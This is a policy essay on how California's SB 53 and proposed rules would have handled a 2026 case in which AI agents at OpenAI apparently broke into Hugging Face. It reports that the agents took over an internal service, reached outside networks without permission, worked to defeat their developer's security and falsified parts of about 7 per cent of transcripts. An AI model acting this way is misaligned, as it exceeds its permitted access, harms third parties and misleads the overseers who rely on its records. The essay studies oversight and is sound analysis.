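SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk go to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says this "suddenly" makes the office an important body for frontier AI.

Quarterly summaries would have been of little use in July. A company that filed at the end of each quarter would have sent summaries around 30 June and 30 September. In June, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, so whoever wrote that month's summary probably wouldn't have known either. The September summary would have arrived ten weeks after OpenAI's public statement. Quarterly summaries are more likely to help with slower changes, such as a company letting agents approve one another's code.

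Incident reports are faster, but SB 53 defines incidents narrowly and may not have covered a break-in that injured nobody. The closest match is its clause on models that deceive their developer, which applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, all on a small scale. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that meets the clause's condition. These reports are confidential, so outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed one.

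The November report on AI safety that Governor Newsom commissioned recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. The shorter deadline would have made little difference once OpenAI understood what had happened, because OpenAI published a statement within a day. It could have mattered more after 5 July, when staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. With a 15-day deadline, a report to the state would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. With a 48-hour deadline, it would have been due on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

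This would have worked only if the definition had covered compromises of the developer's own systems. But a definition that covered every attempt to bypass a control would produce too many reports. OpenAI has reviewed millions of past agent runs for misbehaviour. If it reviewed 5 million runs and one in 10,000 contained an attempt, it would have to file 500 reports. A better rule might require a report only when an attempt succeeds, for instance when an agent gains administrator access or reaches an outside network without permission. That would have covered the events of 26 May and 5 July but not the failed attempt on 8 May.

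The state would also have needed someone to read the report and act on it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency and verification may be too slow without the power to respond to an emergency. The July dates support this, since even a prompt report would have left California only four days to understand a complicated intrusion, and the state would have had no authority to stop the evaluations.

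### Employees who know more than the reports

Managers can leave an overruled safety objection out of a risk summary, but the person who raised it still knows about it. Under SB 53, developers may not use rules or contracts to stop covered employees from disclosing serious dangers, or retaliate against those who do. The law also created a channel for companies and the public to report possible incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025). Hugging Face could have used that channel, though the victim of a cyberattack may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

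Whistleblower protection depends on an employee recognising the danger. One OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but nothing in the company's account suggests that the team thought anyone was hiding a serious risk. The protection is more useful when an employee understands the problem and management disagrees.

SB 53 protects employees with safety responsibilities but leaves out others who may know just as much. The November report recommends extending protection to contractors and former employees, which would help someone who resigned over a decision to resume training and wanted to speak afterwards. It might not help researchers like Wijk and colleagues, who worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices and so may not count as contractors. Legislators could solve this by protecting anyone with access to a developer's systems under an agreement with the company.

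Confidential tips are hard to count, so an official shouldn't treat a year with few recorded tips as evidence that nothing went wrong. But she can use a tip to decide which internal records to ask for.

### Auditors, verifiers and evaluators on site

An auditor can look for problems that nobody has reported. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but legislators removed the requirement. The yearly audits in Illinois won't start until January 2028.

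Annual audits are better suited to checking stable procedures than to catching fast-moving incidents. In the OpenAI case, 74 days passed between the first known warning sign and the public statement. A single audit visit on a random day would have had about a 20 per cent chance of falling in that period, and the auditor would still have had to find the right logs. An earlier audit could have been more useful if it had checked whether the rules for escalating an alert were clear and whether staff followed them.

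California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which would examine AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a January version of SB 813 that would have created a state commission to run the system, but legislators amended the bill again before passing it.

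SB 813 apparently doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, since the November report recommends making verification mandatory. The report also recommends testing throughout training, development and deployment. A review just before release would have missed OpenAI's prototype, which the company never planned to release.

METR's work at OpenAI is the closest thing so far to an independent inspection of internal use. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited the researchers back after they pointed out gaps in the data. It eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

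Even with that access, Wijk and colleagues could not read all of the long transcripts themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

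The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further by trying to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts.

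Evaluators who work inside a company permanently, with the kind of access Anthropic has promised, would not have to wait for an invitation after an incident. An evaluator working inside OpenAI by June could have asked why the responders let the test continue, but only if she could see security alerts. Someone with access only to test results might have missed the problem entirely, as OpenAI's leaders did.

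The European Commission's power to demand information, backed by fines since August 2026, might not have covered the main model in the attack, because OpenAI could argue that a prototype it never offered in Europe falls outside the AI Act. The Commission could presumably still ask about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack if OpenAI sells that model in Europe. Officials can use an information request to obtain internal documents that a routine filing would leave out, but they have to know enough to ask for the right ones.

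| Instrument | Access | Who pays | Who reads the result | Produced so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | None; the developer writes them | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential filings |
| SB 53 incident reports | None beyond what the developer reports | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential filings; first yearly summary due from January 2027 |
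| Whistleblower protection | What the employee knows | Employee bears the personal risk | Whoever receives the disclosure | No regular public output |
| Illinois audits | Materials reasonably necessary | Presumably the developer | The developer, at least | Nothing before 2028 |
| SB 813 verifiers | Depends on the state's standards | Presumably the developer | The developer; regulators too under the November proposal | State still setting up the system |
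| METR's visits to OpenAI | Transcripts, messages and staff, by invitation | METR, with free computing from OpenAI | OpenAI in full; the public after redaction | A 91-page report |
| EU information requests | Documents and, if necessary, the model | Provider for its answers; Commission for its own evaluation | Commission | Confidential answers |

Lawsuits can also reveal a company's records, because American courts can order a company to hand over internal messages and its managers to testify. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The case could reveal more about the decisions of June and July than any of the reports in the table, but it could also take years or end in a settlement that keeps the documents private.

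### California's recommendations

Newsom ordered the state's review in September, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) refers to agents that worked, "at times independently and at times collectively", to defeat their developers' security. The order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

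The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. It deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves out harms such as discrimination and job losses. Besides the changes to incident reports and whistleblower protection, it recommends that California:

- set baseline safety, security and transparency standards, instead of leaving companies to write their own
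- require independent testing and license the organisations that do it
- consider assigning evaluations to those organisations itself
- require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down
- gain the power to order an emergency shutdown
- gain the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors

It also recommends disclosure of the computing used to automate AI development.

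Under the shutdown proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, adds that an order would take effect immediately but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate afterwards.

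The shutdown power would have been useless during the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. A developer that has lost track of its agents can't tell the state what to shut down. The power therefore depends heavily on the other recommendations, particularly reports about smaller incidents and verifiers who can see internal systems.

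The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December, which would give them a little over two weeks. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law." Anthropic said the report's attention to independent evaluation was encouraging.

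### Cost and confidentiality

Companies can object that outside testing is expensive. METR took no payment for its work at OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing to study roughly a week of activity. Mandatory testing throughout development would cost much more, and the November report would add a surcharge to the fees companies pay auditors.

This objection is weak for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and the $400,000 is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of that. The computing for a hundred such investigations would cost less than 1 per cent of that budget. The objection is stronger for a small company that trains one large model, so legislators could start with the large developers that SB 53 already singles out.

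Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because an investigator needs to see details that would help a competitor or an attacker. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report containing more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 of the excerpts. Some of the unpublished excerpts might have helped readers judge the conclusions, and some might have revealed how OpenAI trains its models.

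California's proposal deals with this by having verifiers give regulators their unredacted findings. The public could read a shorter version, while an official checked that the company hadn't used secrecy as a pretext to cut anything embarrassing. The state would have to protect these files well, since a collection of unpatched weaknesses at several AI companies would be an obvious target for hackers. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

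### Independence and state capacity

Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill have reasons to be gentle with it, as METR's Rif Saurous told California senators. Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about this in their own report. They worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

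If the state assigned evaluations, a company could not choose a lenient auditor. A right of access would also let evaluators return the following year after publishing findings the company disliked. But the threat of losing a licence will be weak if few organisations can do the work. If California had five licensed verifiers and revoked one licence, it would lose a fifth of its testing capacity, and the other four would have to take over that verifier's unfinished reviews.

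People also move between companies, research groups and government. The Carnegie guide to SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote lists a contributor now at Anthropic, an adviser now at OpenAI and a writer now at the Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, but they suggest that a rule against any past connection with the companies would exclude many of the people who understand the systems. It would be more practical to require reviewers to disclose past employers and to bar them from reviewing those employers for a few years.

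Under the recommendations, the state's Office of Emergency Services would receive incident reports within 48 hours and investigate after every shutdown, in addition to its work on fires and earthquakes. The state would need staff who can do this work, and a wider definition of an incident would give them more reports to sort.

Three people worked on the OpenAI case, on and off, for about four weeks, which gives a rough idea of the staff needed. If the state received 40 reports a year that each required a similar investigation, it would need about ten full-time investigators. That is a small team for a state government, but the state would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. A full search for root causes, of the kind METR recommends, would take longer, so the state would probably have to reserve it for a few cases.

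Newsom's proposal may not pay for these investigators, because CalMatters describes its surcharge on audit fees as funding CalCompute, a public cloud that would give more people access to AI. Legislators could split the money between CalCompute and the investigators, or charge developers directly, as New York does for its new office. A direct charge would be steadier, because surcharge revenue would depend on how much companies pay their auditors rather than on the number of incidents, which will determine the state's workload.
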